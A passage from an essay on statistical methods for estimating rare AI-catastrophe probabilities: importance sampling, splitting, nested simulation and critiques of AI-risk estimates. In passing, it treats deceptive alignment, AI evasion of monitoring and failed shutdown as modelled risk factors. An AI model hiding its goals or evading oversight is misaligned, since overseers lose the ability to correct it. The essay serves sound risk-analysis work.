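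When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of catastrophes, reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes about 100 catastrophes, however rare they are. The last column of the table assumes two minutes per run, as with the drone simulator described earlier.

| True p | Runs for a 10% relative error | Time at two minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
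| 10% | 900 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 9,900 | 14 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 3.8 years |
| 1 in a million | about 100 million | 380 years |

If the catastrophe probability p is far below some bound, showing that it is below the bound takes fewer runs than estimating p itself. By the rule of three, about 3 million runs without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million.

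Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) show how many runs crude simulation can need. They compared it with their tool, ProbReach, which computes a guaranteed interval for the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state. In one test, they estimated the probability that a thermostat starting from a random temperature would be heating, with the temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, at a particular moment. Crude simulation took about 230 billion runs and nine hours of processor time to produce an estimate of 9.44 in 100 million. The confidence interval ran from zero to 5.1 in a million, which is 54 times the estimate. ProbReach took 268 seconds to place the probability between 9.44 and 9.52 in 100 million. Narrowing the simulation's interval to a width of one in a billion would have taken 2.3 × 10^19 runs, or about 100,000 years at the same speed.

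Much of that computation comes from the Hoeffding formula, which Shmarov and Zuliani used to choose the number of runs. The simulation produced about 21,700 hits, enough for a relative error of 0.7 percent. A binomial interval with the same 99.999 percent confidence would have run from about 9.2 to 9.7 in 100 million, and narrowing it to a width of one in a billion would take about 7 trillion runs. ProbReach was also fast because only the starting temperature was random. Still, rarity does not slow exact methods the way it slows sampling, which is another reason to consider solving a coarser model exactly.

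Rarity doesn't matter much when the threshold is ten percent. A model with a p of a few in a million passes the test that requires 29 clean runs almost every time. Rarity becomes a problem when the threshold is low. For a threshold of one in 10,000, with an indifference region from 0.8 to 1.2 times the threshold as before, the fixed test takes about 670,000 runs, compared with about 600 for a threshold of ten percent. A laptop can do this quickly for the four-state model, but the drone simulator would take two and a half years.

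Low thresholds make sense when a risk recurs. A weekly risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 5 percent over ten years. Arief and colleagues work on self-driving cars, which have to improve on a human accident rate of roughly 1.5 per 100 million miles.

### Importance sampling

*Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains the first remedy with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips. We simulate a coin that lands heads once in 8 flips instead, and count each head as a tenth of a head. A thousand flips produce about 125 heads, which count as 12.5, and 12.5 in 1,000 is one in 80. The estimate is the same on average as with the original coin, but it varies less because it rests on about 125 heads instead of 12 or 13.

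For a model with many steps, importance sampling works as follows. We choose new probabilities for the moves, so that catastrophe becomes more common, and simulate n runs with them. Each catastrophic run gets a weight, the likelihood ratio:

weight = (probability of the history in the model) / (probability of the history under the new probabilities).

The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the catastrophic runs divided by n, the total number of runs. If the new probabilities make a catastrophic history a thousand times as common, each occurrence counts a thousandth as much, so on average the history contributes its original probability to the estimate.

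A rare variant of the four-state model shows the gain. It divides both catastrophe probabilities by 10,000 and adds the difference to Safe.

| From | to Racing | to Regulated | to Safe | to Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.0499994 | 0.0000006 |
| Regulated | 0 | 0.948 | 0.0519998 | 0.0000002 |

Histories spend the same time in Racing and Regulated as before, so p is also 10,000 times smaller, at 7.39 in a million. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 13.5 million runs to estimate p with a relative error of 10 percent.

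Now suppose we simulate with the probabilities of the original four-state model. Take a history that stays in Racing for two more quarters, moves to Regulated and then suffers a catastrophe. Its weight is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.0000002) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.002) = 1/10,000.

Everything cancels except the last step, as it does in every other catastrophic history, because each contains exactly one move to Catastrophe and no move to Safe. If 74 of 1,000 runs end in catastrophe, the estimate is 0.074/10,000, or 7.4 in a million. Dividing the Clopper-Pearson interval by 10,000 as well gives a range of 5.85 to 9.20 in a million. The relative error is the same as for the original model, so about 1,250 runs give the same relative precision as 13.5 million ordinary runs.

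The ideal change of probabilities would produce only catastrophic histories, in the same relative proportions as in the model. Each history would then have weight p, the probability of catastrophe, so a single run would give the exact answer. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, define this ideal as the model's distribution conditioned on the rare event. We can't use it directly because its definition contains p, which we are trying to estimate.

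For the rare variant, we can get close to the ideal by using the solution for an unlimited horizon, which removes the moves to Safe. From Racing, the probability of moving to Catastrophe becomes 0.0757 and to Regulated 0.0243. From Regulated, the probability of moving to Catastrophe becomes 0.052. Every catastrophic run now has a weight of 7.92 in a million, and 93 percent of runs reach Catastrophe by quarter 40. Eight runs are enough for a relative error below 10 percent. However, calculating these probabilities requires almost solving the model first.

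### How a change of probabilities goes wrong

Jégourel and colleagues say that sampling should make catastrophe common while keeping the catastrophic histories in roughly the same relative proportions as in the model. Otherwise, some of these histories rarely appear in the sample but have enormous weights. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) also identifies this combination of rare appearance and enormous weight as the source of the difficulty.

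Suppose someone concentrates on the direct route from Racing to Catastrophe because it accounts for four fifths of the risk. They raise the probability of that transition to 0.056 and cut the probability of moving from Racing to Regulated from 0.05 to one in ten million. In Regulated, they use the original four-state probabilities. About 55 percent of runs now end in catastrophe, up from 7 percent, so the change looks like an improvement.

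With 10,000 runs, the usual estimate is about 5.91 in a million, and the relative error computed from the sample is 0.9 percent. The 95 percent interval is 5.8 to 6.0 in a million, but the true value is 7.39 in a million. The estimate is too low because no run reached Catastrophe through Regulated. In about one experiment in 3,400, a run does take that route, and its weight of 50 raises the estimate to 0.5 percent, nearly 700 times the true value.

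The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates exactly offset the usual underestimates when averaged over all experiments, but a single experiment will usually underestimate the risk. Getting the true relative error down to 10 percent would take about 135 million runs, ten times as many as crude Monte Carlo needs. If the new probability of moving to Regulated were exactly zero, even the average would be too low, because no run would include the fifth of the risk that depends on that move.

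The missing part can be much larger than a fifth. Arief and colleagues prove a theorem about a quantity X that follows the standard bell curve, where the rare event is that X is very high or very low. The user samples from a bell curve centred on the high threshold and misses the low side. With thresholds of 4 and −3, the true probability is 0.00138, almost all of it from the low side, but the estimate settles near 0.0000317, which is 44 times too low. With 10,000 runs, the relative error computed from the sample would be about 2 percent, and the user would see no sign of a problem, because a value of −3 or lower would appear only about once in a trillion runs. When it did appear, it would have a weight of nearly 500 million or more.

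For a known system, Arief and colleagues divide the rare event into regions, find the most probable point in each, and sample from a mixture that covers all of them. In the four-state model, this would mean reserving some runs for each route. The method works only if the user has found every important route.

When the model's probabilities are available, the user can also calculate the largest possible weight before simulating. Under the bad change above, the original probability of moving to Regulated is 500,000 times the changed one, and the original probability of moving from there to Catastrophe is 1/10,000 of the changed one, so a run that takes this path has a weight of 50. That is so large compared with an estimate of a few millionths that the sample's relative error can't be trusted, however small it is.

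### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling changes how the model behaves, but splitting, the other main method, does not. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that this makes splitting easier to apply to complex models. The user needs to be able to save a run's state and restart from it, but doesn't need to know the probability of every step.

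*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) illustrates splitting with one of its original uses, estimating the probability that a neutron passes through a shield. Very few neutrons get all the way through, but many get through the first centimetre, many of those get through the second, and so on. Each depth is a level, and a neutron must pass the shallower levels to reach a deeper one. The probability of getting through the shield is therefore the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

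Suppose catastrophe in a model requires six successive failures, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. First, we simulate 5,400 runs from the starting state and stop each one when it reaches the first failure or can no longer do so. About 540 reach it, and we save their states at that point. Then we start 5,400 new runs, each from a saved state chosen at random, and count how many reach the second failure. We continue this way for six rounds and multiply the shares of runs that reached the next failure in each round. If each share is close to 0.1, the estimated probability of catastrophe is close to one in a million.

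The crude formula gives a relative error of √(0.9 / (5,400 × 0.1)) for a single level, and the square of that is 1/600. When we multiply estimates whose errors are small and independent, the squares of their relative errors approximately add up. For six levels the sum is 6/600, or 1/100, so the overall relative error is about 10 percent. This takes 32,400 partial runs instead of 100 million whole ones. Using the formula that Jegourel and colleagues give for splitting, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.84 to 1.24 in a million.

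Ten percent is the best case. The saved states may differ in how likely they are to lead to catastrophe, and many of the later runs descend from the same few early ones, so their results are not independent. We therefore cannot apply the Clopper-Pearson formula to the catastrophes in the last round as if they came from independent runs. A simple check is to repeat the whole procedure, say 20 times with different seeds, and see how much the estimates vary.

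Another version of splitting makes copies of promising runs while they are in progress. In an example from Budde, Biagi and colleagues, a success is at least three heads in eight flips. With the coin that lands heads once in 80 flips, the chance of success is about one in 10,000. If the first flip is heads, we split the run into seven copies that continue independently, and each success among them counts as 1/7. If a copy gets a second head, we can split it again into five, and each success among those counts as 1/35.

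### Choosing the levels

The number of partial runs needed depends on the number of levels. The table shows the total, calculated with the same formula, for a relative error of 10 percent when p is one in a million and all levels are equally difficult.

| Levels | Probability of passing each | Partial runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.000001 | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 400,000 |
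| 3 | 0.01 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 32,400 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 29,500 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 39,800 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few levels. Adding more levels shortens the runs between them, but saving and restarting states also takes time. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes how most runs die out before reaching the target when there are too few levels, and how the overhead becomes large when there are too many.

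The levels should also be about equally difficult. Suppose one of the six has a probability of 0.001 and the other five have 0.25 each. The product is still about one in a million, but reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes about 100,000 runs per level instead of 5,400. With only 100 runs per level, in about 90 percent of experiments no run would pass the difficult level, and the estimate would be zero.

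To place levels, we need a score for how close a run is to catastrophe. In a version of EleutherAI's model with random fluctuations and inputs that make a bad outcome rare, an obvious candidate is the uncooperative share of AI labour. It starts at 5 percent, so the levels could be 6, 7, 8 and 9 percent on the way to the 10 percent line. A good score would also include the stocks for monitoring and evasion, because two runs at 8 percent can have very different prospects if monitoring works well in one and evasion has built up in the other.

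A score can also be misleading if it ignores timing. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that earlier automatic methods don't work when an event is rare because of unlikely timing. Dengler and colleagues describe a system that fails only if its backup power supply fails before the mains grid does. The shortest path to failure requires the backup to fail twice, as early as possible each time, while the grid lasts almost as long as it can. A score that only counts the failures still needed doesn't show whether a run is on this path. Dengler and colleagues' method includes how long each component has been running in the score, and can also stop a run that no longer has time to reach the target before the horizon.

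Adaptive splitting chooses the levels during the simulation, though the user still has to supply the score. Cérou and Guyader proposed such a method in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (2007) because users often know too little about a system to place the levels themselves. In the version Jegourel and colleagues describe in a 2015 paper, the user chooses what proportion of runs to keep. The program simulates all the runs, finds the score that this proportion reached, discards the runs that fell short and replaces them with new ones that start from that score. This requires a lot of memory, so they suggest finding the levels with a rough adaptive run and then fixing them for the main simulation.

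### When catastrophe comes in a single jump

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) assumes that there are intermediate states that runs visit much more often than the target and pass through on the way to it. The rare variant of the four-state model has no such states. A run in Racing can move to Catastrophe in any quarter with a probability of 0.0000006, and no earlier event makes this more likely. Some routes to Catastrophe pass through Regulated, but Regulated is safer than Racing.

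Splitting increases the number of runs that reach a dangerous state such as Racing, but it doesn't make the final step from that state to catastrophe any more likely. However often we restarted runs from Racing, each simulated quarter there would have the same 0.0000006 chance of catastrophe, so we would need about 1.7 million of these quarters across all runs for each catastrophe.

Hazard-rate models such as Gan's have the same structure. Importance sampling suits them better, because the user can multiply the hazard rate and then weight the runs to correct for the change.

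Sometimes a jump looks sudden only because of the quantity we are watching. In the toy model in Perrier (2025), *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, damage is zero while a parameter stays below a critical value, and large once the parameter crosses it. Perrier suggests that the parameter might represent the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on a system, but leaves its meaning open. Levels based on damage would be useless, because damage stays at zero until the crossing. Levels based on the parameter's distance from the critical value could work if the parameter moved gradually.

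A modeller can also replace a jump with a sequence of smaller steps, such as a training failure, a missed warning and a failed shutdown. This makes splitting possible but changes the model. Each new step needs a justified probability, and guessing 0.01 for each of three steps is no better supported than guessing one in a million for the whole jump.

### Methods that tune themselves

If a good change of probabilities is hard to work out by hand, a program can search for one. The cross-entropy method starts with a rough change that produces at least a few catastrophes. It then fits the probabilities to the weighted catastrophic runs, simulates again with them, and repeats. The aim is to minimise the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the ideal one, which contains only catastrophic histories.

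For a small Markov chain, the update is just counting. The new probability of a move is the weighted number of times catastrophic runs made that move, divided by the weighted number of moves they made from the same state, including staying there. If we start the rare variant with the original four-state probabilities and do enough runs, a single update gives almost the best possible result:

| From | to Racing | to Regulated | to Safe | to Catastrophe |
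|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.891 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Regulated | 0 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.084 |

Six runs with these probabilities are enough for a relative error of about 10 percent. The zeros under Safe don't bias the estimate, because no catastrophic history passes through Safe.

A larger model has too many moves to adjust one by one, so Jégourel and colleagues (2012) use one multiplier for each kind of event. They tested this on a repair model with 40,320 states, where components fail and are repaired at random and the rare event is the failure of every component of one type. With 10,000 runs per round, the long-term average was within 1.7 percent of the exact answer from PRISM, and the variance was more than 100,000 times lower than with crude Monte Carlo. A chemical model with about 10^15 states needed only three multipliers and 1,000 runs per round. The variance seemed to fall by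 a factor of about ten million, but there was no exact answer to compare with.

The method updates its probabilities using only catastrophes that have already occurred in its runs. If the first round of the rare variant contains only five, there is a 33 percent chance that all of them came directly from Racing. The update would then set the probability of moving to Regulated to zero, and no later round could produce a catastrophe that passes through Regulated.

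Jégourel and colleagues guard against this by halving the multiplier of any event that does not appear in a round, instead of setting it to zero. This gives the event more chances to appear, but its probability keeps falling if it doesn't. Nineteen halvings take 0.05 to about one in ten million, the value in the bad example above. They also mention adding back a small fraction of the initial values after each round, which seems safer because it keeps every event's value above a minimum.

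Even if the tuning went badly, the estimate is unbiased as long as we fix the tuned probabilities, do new runs with them, and leave every move that can lead to catastrophe with a positive probability. Reusing runs from the tuning rounds saves time, but we should decide in advance which rounds to include. Choosing them after seeing their estimates is the same error as stopping when the result looks good.

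The confidence interval is less reliable. It is usually calculated from the variance of the observed weights, which Jégourel and colleagues warn may be a very poor indicator of the true variance. In their chemical model, the first set of multipliers appeared to give a very low variance, but later rounds showed that this was wrong. They also don't prove that their algorithm converges. Adaptive splitting has a somewhat better theoretical basis. Arief and colleagues report proofs that its estimates are unbiased and approximately follow a bell curve when there are many runs. But they know of no proof of efficiency for the version normally used on black-box systems, which generates new samples by making small random changes to old ones.

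If no catastrophic run can have a weight above W, the Hoeffding interval again has guaranteed coverage, with a half-width W times as large as for ordinary counting. When all the weights are equal, as in the first change of probabilities above, the Clopper-Pearson interval also works.

Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Their method trains a neural network to mark out a region of conditions that is certain to include every catastrophic one, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. A poor network makes the region too large and the bound too high, but the bound remains valid. This guarantee assumes that making any condition more extreme can never turn a catastrophe into a safe outcome. That may be reasonable for a car reacting to the vehicle in front, but it could fail in a model of AI development such as Gan's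 two-country model, where capping only the leader's risk raises the global risk.

### Routes that are not in the code

All of these methods redistribute effort among histories that the model can already produce. A route missing from the model's code has probability zero, however many runs we do. If someone adds a move from Safe to Catastrophe to the sampling probabilities but not to the model, any run that makes that move gets a weight of zero, because the numerator of the likelihood ratio is the model's own probability. Splitting can only restart runs from states that earlier runs have reached, and cross-entropy tuning can only favour events that lead to catastrophe in the model.

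Leaving a small risk out of the model matters more when the calculated probability is small. In the rare variant, a history spends about 23 of its 40 quarters in Safe on average. If Safe had a one in a million chance per quarter of turning into Catastrophe, p would rise from 7.4 to about 30 in a million. Adding the same transition to the original model would raise its 7.39 percent by only about 0.002 percentage points.

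## When the inputs themselves are uncertain

The calculations so far treat the model's probabilities as known. In a model of AI development, nobody knows them, so a modeller may give each input a range or a distribution instead of a single value. The catastrophe probability p then varies with the input values, and so can the answer to "is p under ten percent?"

Suppose a modeller considers only two sets of inputs, or worlds. In the mild world p is 1 percent, and in the harsh world it is 40 percent. The modeller gives the mild world a weight of 80 percent and the harsh one 20 percent. The average catastrophe probability is

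0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.088,

or 8.8 percent, which passes the test. But a fifth of the weight lies on a world where p is four times the threshold. If the harsh world had a weight of 25 percent, the average would be 10.75 percent and the test would fail. The verdict changes at a weight of 23.1 percent.

More runs don't reduce uncertainty about the weight. With a weight of 20 percent, the average over a million runs is within about 0.06 percentage points of 8.8 percent, and with a weight of 25 percent it is just as close to 10.75 percent. Both results are correct for the weight the modeller entered.

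The average and the share of weight under the threshold suit different decisions. Someone who must accept or refuse the risk now, and who believes the weights, should use the average, because it is their probability of catastrophe. The share matters more if they can find out which world they are in before deciding, because they could then proceed in the mild world and hold back in the harsh one. A regulator who distrusts the weights might also require p to be under ten percent in worlds that hold at least 95 percent of the weight. The example fails that rule even though its average is under ten percent.

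EleutherAI's 35 percent is the share of sampled worlds that cross its threshold for uncooperative labour. Its main model is deterministic, so p is 0 or 1 in each world, and the average p equals that share.

### One loop or two

Single-loop simulation, the simplest approach, draws a world at the start of each run and simulates one history in it. It estimates the average probability of catastrophe across worlds. In the two-world example, each run ends in catastrophe with probability 8.8 percent and the runs are independent, so the Clopper-Pearson interval and Wald's test work as before. However, the number of catastrophes has the same distribution as in a model with a fixed p of 8.8 percent, so we can't tell from the count that a harsh world exists.

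Nested simulation can estimate how likely it is that the probability of catastrophe, p, falls below a given threshold when the inputs are uncertain. An outer loop draws M worlds, each with its own input values, and an inner loop simulates N runs in each world. The share of the N runs that end in catastrophe estimates p for that world, and the user counts how many of the M estimates fall below the threshold.

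The two loops deal with different sources of variation, which the law of total variance separates. If Y is 1 for a run that ends in catastrophe and 0 for any other,

variance of Y = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first term measures chance within a world, and the second measures differences between worlds. In the two-world example, the terms are 0.0559 and 0.0243, so differences between the worlds account for 30 percent of the total.

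For M worlds with N runs each, the variance of the estimated average is

(variance of p)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(MN).

Extra inner runs shrink only the second term. With 100 worlds and 1,000 runs in each, the standard error is 1.56 percentage points, almost all of it from chance variation in how many of the 100 worlds are harsh. A single-loop simulation with the same 100,000 runs has a standard error of 0.09 points. Treating the nested runs as 100,000 independent ones would therefore give an interval about 17 times too narrow.

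### Too few runs per world

To estimate the share of worlds under the threshold, the inner loop needs enough runs to tell which side each world is on. Take the four-state model again, but let the quarterly risk of catastrophe in Racing be anything from 0.002 to 0.010, with every value equally likely and the difference taken from the move to Safe. Histories spend 9.852 quarters in Racing on average, so

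p = 0.0148 + 9.852 × (quarterly risk in Racing).

This gives values of p from 3.5 to 11.3 percent. The average is still 7.39 percent, and p is under the threshold in 83.1 percent of the worlds. The table shows the estimates a nested simulation would produce with 100,000 total runs.

| Worlds | Runs per world | Share under 10%, on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 92.6% | 0.1 |
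| 20,000 | 5 | 68.5% | 0.3 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 71.3% | 0.7 |
| 800 | 125 | 78.6% | 1.5 |
| 160 | 625 | 82.6% | 3.0 |
| 32 | 3,125 | 83.2% | 6.6 |

With one run per world, each estimate of p is either 0 or 100 percent, so the program just reports the share of runs without a catastrophe. With 25 runs, a world where p is 8 percent has three or more catastrophes about a third of the time, which makes its estimate at least 12 percent. More worlds lie below the threshold than above it, so this noise moves more estimates up across the threshold than down. The small standard errors in the upper rows are misleading because they measure how much the answer varies, not how far it is from the truth. Of these splits, 160 worlds with 625 runs each has the smallest total error.

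There is a general rule for the split. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) credits Lee with showing in 1998 that, for a probability of exceeding a threshold, the bias shrinks like 1/N and the variance like 1/M. If the bias is b/N, the variance is v/M and the budget is T = MN runs, the mean squared error is

b²/N² + vN/T,

which is smallest when N = (2b²T/v)^(1/3). The number of runs per world should therefore grow with the cube root of the budget, and the number of worlds with its square, the two-thirds power. A thousand times the budget means ten times as many runs per world and a hundred times as many worlds.

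The rule gives only growth rates, and the constants depend on the problem. In a financial example in *Sample Recycling Method* (2021), the best way to divide a million runs is 760 scenarios with 1,316 runs each. If drawing a world takes a lot of computation, for example because each one needs its own calibration, it is better to draw fewer worlds and run each one more times. *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) derives that the number of runs per world should grow roughly as the cube root of the computation needed to draw a world.

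Giving every world the same number of runs is wasteful, because only the worlds near the threshold need many. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) describes an algorithm that estimates each world's distance from the threshold, compares it with the noise in that estimate, and adds runs until the noise is small enough by comparison. This resembles running a sequential test in every world.

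Users who record the inputs of every run can also fit a curve of catastrophe rates against inputs, so that each world's estimate draws on runs from neighbouring worlds. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) cites a result that about one run per world is sufficient if the true curve is smooth enough. A model with a sudden tipping point would be a poor candidate for this method because its curve may not be smooth enough.

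When the model is small enough for exact model checking, the inner loop is unnecessary. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) draws input values at random, checks the resulting models and computes confidence bounds on the share that meet the specification. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of states or uncertain inputs, and several thousand were enough for tight bounds on the paper's benchmarks. For the four-state model, if 831 of 1,000 exactly solved worlds are under the threshold, a 95 percent interval for the share is about 81 to 85 percent.

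That interval still depends on the modeller having chosen the right distribution for the inputs. Suppose two modellers have no data and agree only that the quarterly risk in Racing is between 0.001 and 0.040. One treats all values as equally likely, and the other treats all orders of magnitude as equally likely. The first gets an average p of 21.7 percent, with 20 percent of the weight under the threshold, while the second gets 11.9 percent, with 58 percent of the weight under it. In a related argument about models of successive layers of protection against AI catastrophe, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds? Risk and uncertainty about AI existential risk* that indifference about the inputs leads to a higher probability of doom than one might first think, because of how the layers depend on each other.

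### A narrow interval from wide disagreement

A June 2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed, estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, a tool from industrial safety that places threats and preventive barriers on one side of a central event and consequences on the other. The model has six threats, and each leads to loss of control only if all of its barriers fail. For example, deceptive alignment, where an AI system hides its real goals, has a probability of 0.20, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. Multiplying these four numbers gives 0.027, and the model adds up the results for all six threats.

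Every input has a range, which for a barrier is typically 10 percentage points either side of the central value. In 1,000 iterations with independent draws, the median probability of losing control was 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the results were between 11.3 and 14.4 percent. Each iteration calculates this probability with a formula, so the method needs no inner loop, and the interval describes how much the probability varies with the inputs.

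According to the preprint, this interval is much narrower than the range of expert opinion, which runs from 10 to 80 percent in one cited survey. The preprint attributes the difference to the barriers and the chosen distributions, and presents the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

The published interval is narrow mainly because the model draws its 23 inputs independently, so high values for some usually coincide with low values for others, and the errors partly cancel. Recalculating from the published ranges with independent draws gives a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points and a 90 percent interval of about 11.1 to 14.8 percent, slightly wider than the published one. If all the inputs moved together, each at the same percentile of its range, the interval would be about 6.4 to 23.5 percent. A correlation of only 0.2 between every pair of inputs would roughly double the standard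 deviation. Positive correlation also raises the average, to about 13.6 percent if all the inputs move together.

Some correlation among the inputs seems very likely. The same barrier, scalable alignment techniques, appears in three of the six paths, and the model draws its failure probability separately each time. If those techniques work badly against deceptive systems, they probably work badly elsewhere too. All the numbers also come from a small set of reports and the same people's reading of them. According to the table of inputs, several of the ranges are inferred from sources that contain no direct figure.

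In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving all six threat probabilities to the bottom or top of their ranges changes the result to 8.2 or 17.9 percent. Both values are well outside the 90 percent interval because independent draws almost never produce six low or six high values at once.

A modeller can add dependence between inputs without changing their individual ranges. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* recommends doing this with copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. The strength of the dependence then becomes another uncertain input, but leaving it out would assume that the inputs are independent.

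### Multiplying uncertain steps

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities to get a roughly 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Reviewers' own estimates for the steps differed widely. An interactive version of Carlsmith's model replaces each of the six numbers with a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. Widening the distributions around Carlsmith's own estimates lowers the median probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent.

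It would be odd if knowing less about AI made it safer, and the average shows that it doesn't. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y.

If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero, and widening the distributions lowers the median of the product but leaves its average unchanged, as long as each step's average stays the same.

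Suppose, for example, that each of the six steps has a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal weight and independently of the others. The average risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent, the same as if every step were known to be 0.6. But the median is only 2.0 percent, and 66 percent of the weight is on worlds where the risk is below 3 percent, because a single low step cuts the product by two thirds and later steps can't raise it. The average is higher than the median because a few worlds have very high risk.

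*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates for a forecasting contest, bases its main result on this skew. Bates asked 42 people to estimate probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's six steps, conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the survey's summary figures gives a catastrophe probability of 18.7 percent. Bates then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each combining randomly chosen answers to the six questions, usually from different people. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6 percent. About half of them were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher.

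Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that finding out whether we do deserves more research. The second conclusion follows if one accepts the survey as a source of weights. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is harder to defend as an estimate of the risk, because it is a geometric mean, which is not the answer to either of the questions above. For the mild and harsh worlds, the geometric mean is 2.1 percent, but the probability of catastrophe under the same weights is 8.8 percent.

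Bates took the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. The skew matters in that paper because it estimates the probability that the number of civilizations is zero, and a wide distribution can put much weight on zero even when its average is high. The probability of an AI catastrophe is itself an average, so the same argument doesn't lower it.

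Randomly combining different people's answers also discards the correlations within each person's answers. Someone who thinks alignment is hard, for example, may also think that a misaligned system would be hard to contain. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". According to a comparison in the online discussion of the essay, keeping each respondent's six answers together raises the geometric mean from 1.6 to about 2.3 percent, and the ordinary average from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, making all six steps high or low together raises the average from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. Assuming independence can therefore understate the average as well as lower the median.

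The direction of the skew also depends on how the modeller frames the chain. Suppose catastrophe happens unless all six safeguards succeed, and each has a success probability of either 0.3 or 0.9. The average catastrophe probability is then 95.3 percent and the median is 98.0 percent. The same uncertainty about each step now makes high-risk worlds more common. Widening the input distributions can't determine which framing is right, because the framings differ in the model's structure.

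### What tests of real systems can settle

Survey answers are a weak basis for input values, but some inputs, such as how often an AI agent completes a dangerous task, can come from experiments. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses one such experiment by Phuong and colleagues. They split a task into four milestones and ran two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, ten times each, from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. All forty runs of each model failed.

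We want to know what the forty failures imply about an agent that makes many attempts after deployment. At 97.5 percent confidence, we can rule out any set of success probabilities that would give those failures less than a 2.5 percent chance. If the four probabilities are equal, each can be at most 8.8 percent.

Now suppose that a failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Completing the task takes four successes in a row, and in B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, so the probability of completion is at most

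(B − 3) × 0.0881⁴.

The probability of completion stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. But if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. The probability of completion is then about 0.8 percent for 10 attempts and 1.2 percent for 11, so the same forty failures support the 1 percent claim for only 10 attempts.

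The gap grows with the number of attempts. To keep the completion probability below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, about 1,200 clean test runs are enough if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million are necessary if they erase none. To turn test results into a transition probability, a modeller therefore has to know how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. An agent that can save its work to disk is probably closer to the case where failures erase nothing.

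Both limits assume that the success probabilities in the tests are upper bounds on those in deployment, whatever has happened before. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calls this the transport assumption and stresses that the tests don't check it. It would fail if the prepared starting states were harder than those an agent reaches by itself, or if one hidden factor made all attempts succeed together. For a single pass through the four milestones, multiplying the separate bounds gives a probability of at most 0.006 percent. Without any assumption about how the milestones depend on each other, the forty failures provide no more evidence than forty failed attempts at the whole task, and the bound rises to about 9 percent.

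Many other inputs have no comparable tests. Nobody can rerun a race between laboratories a thousand times to count how often it ends in catastrophe. Even ten years of racing without a catastrophe would only show, at 95 percent confidence, that a constant quarterly risk was below 7.2 percent, which is twelve times the value in the four-state model.

### Worst cases and sensitivity

When the evidence gives intervals for the inputs but no weights within them, a modeller can calculate the highest p that the intervals allow. Suppose the quarterly risk in the four-state model is between 0.004 and 0.008 in Racing and between 0.001 and 0.004 in Regulated, with differences again taken from Safe. The largest possible p is

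0.008 × 9.852 + 0.004 × 7.403 = 0.108,

and the smallest is 4.7 percent. A central estimate of 7.39 percent is therefore not enough to show that p is under ten percent.

This bound holds for any correlation between the two inputs. If each interval has a confidence level of 97.5 percent, both contain their true values with a probability of at least 95 percent, so the bound is correct with at least that probability. If the modeller estimates the worst-case p by simulation instead of calculating it, the two intervals and the sampling error have to share the permitted 5 percent chance of error.

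In the four-state model, the worst case is easy to find because p rises with both risks. In other models, the worst case may lie in the middle of a range, or an input that looks protective may increase p, as the one-sided risk ceiling does in Gan's model of two countries. Finding the worst case then requires searching the whole range, and random draws may miss it.

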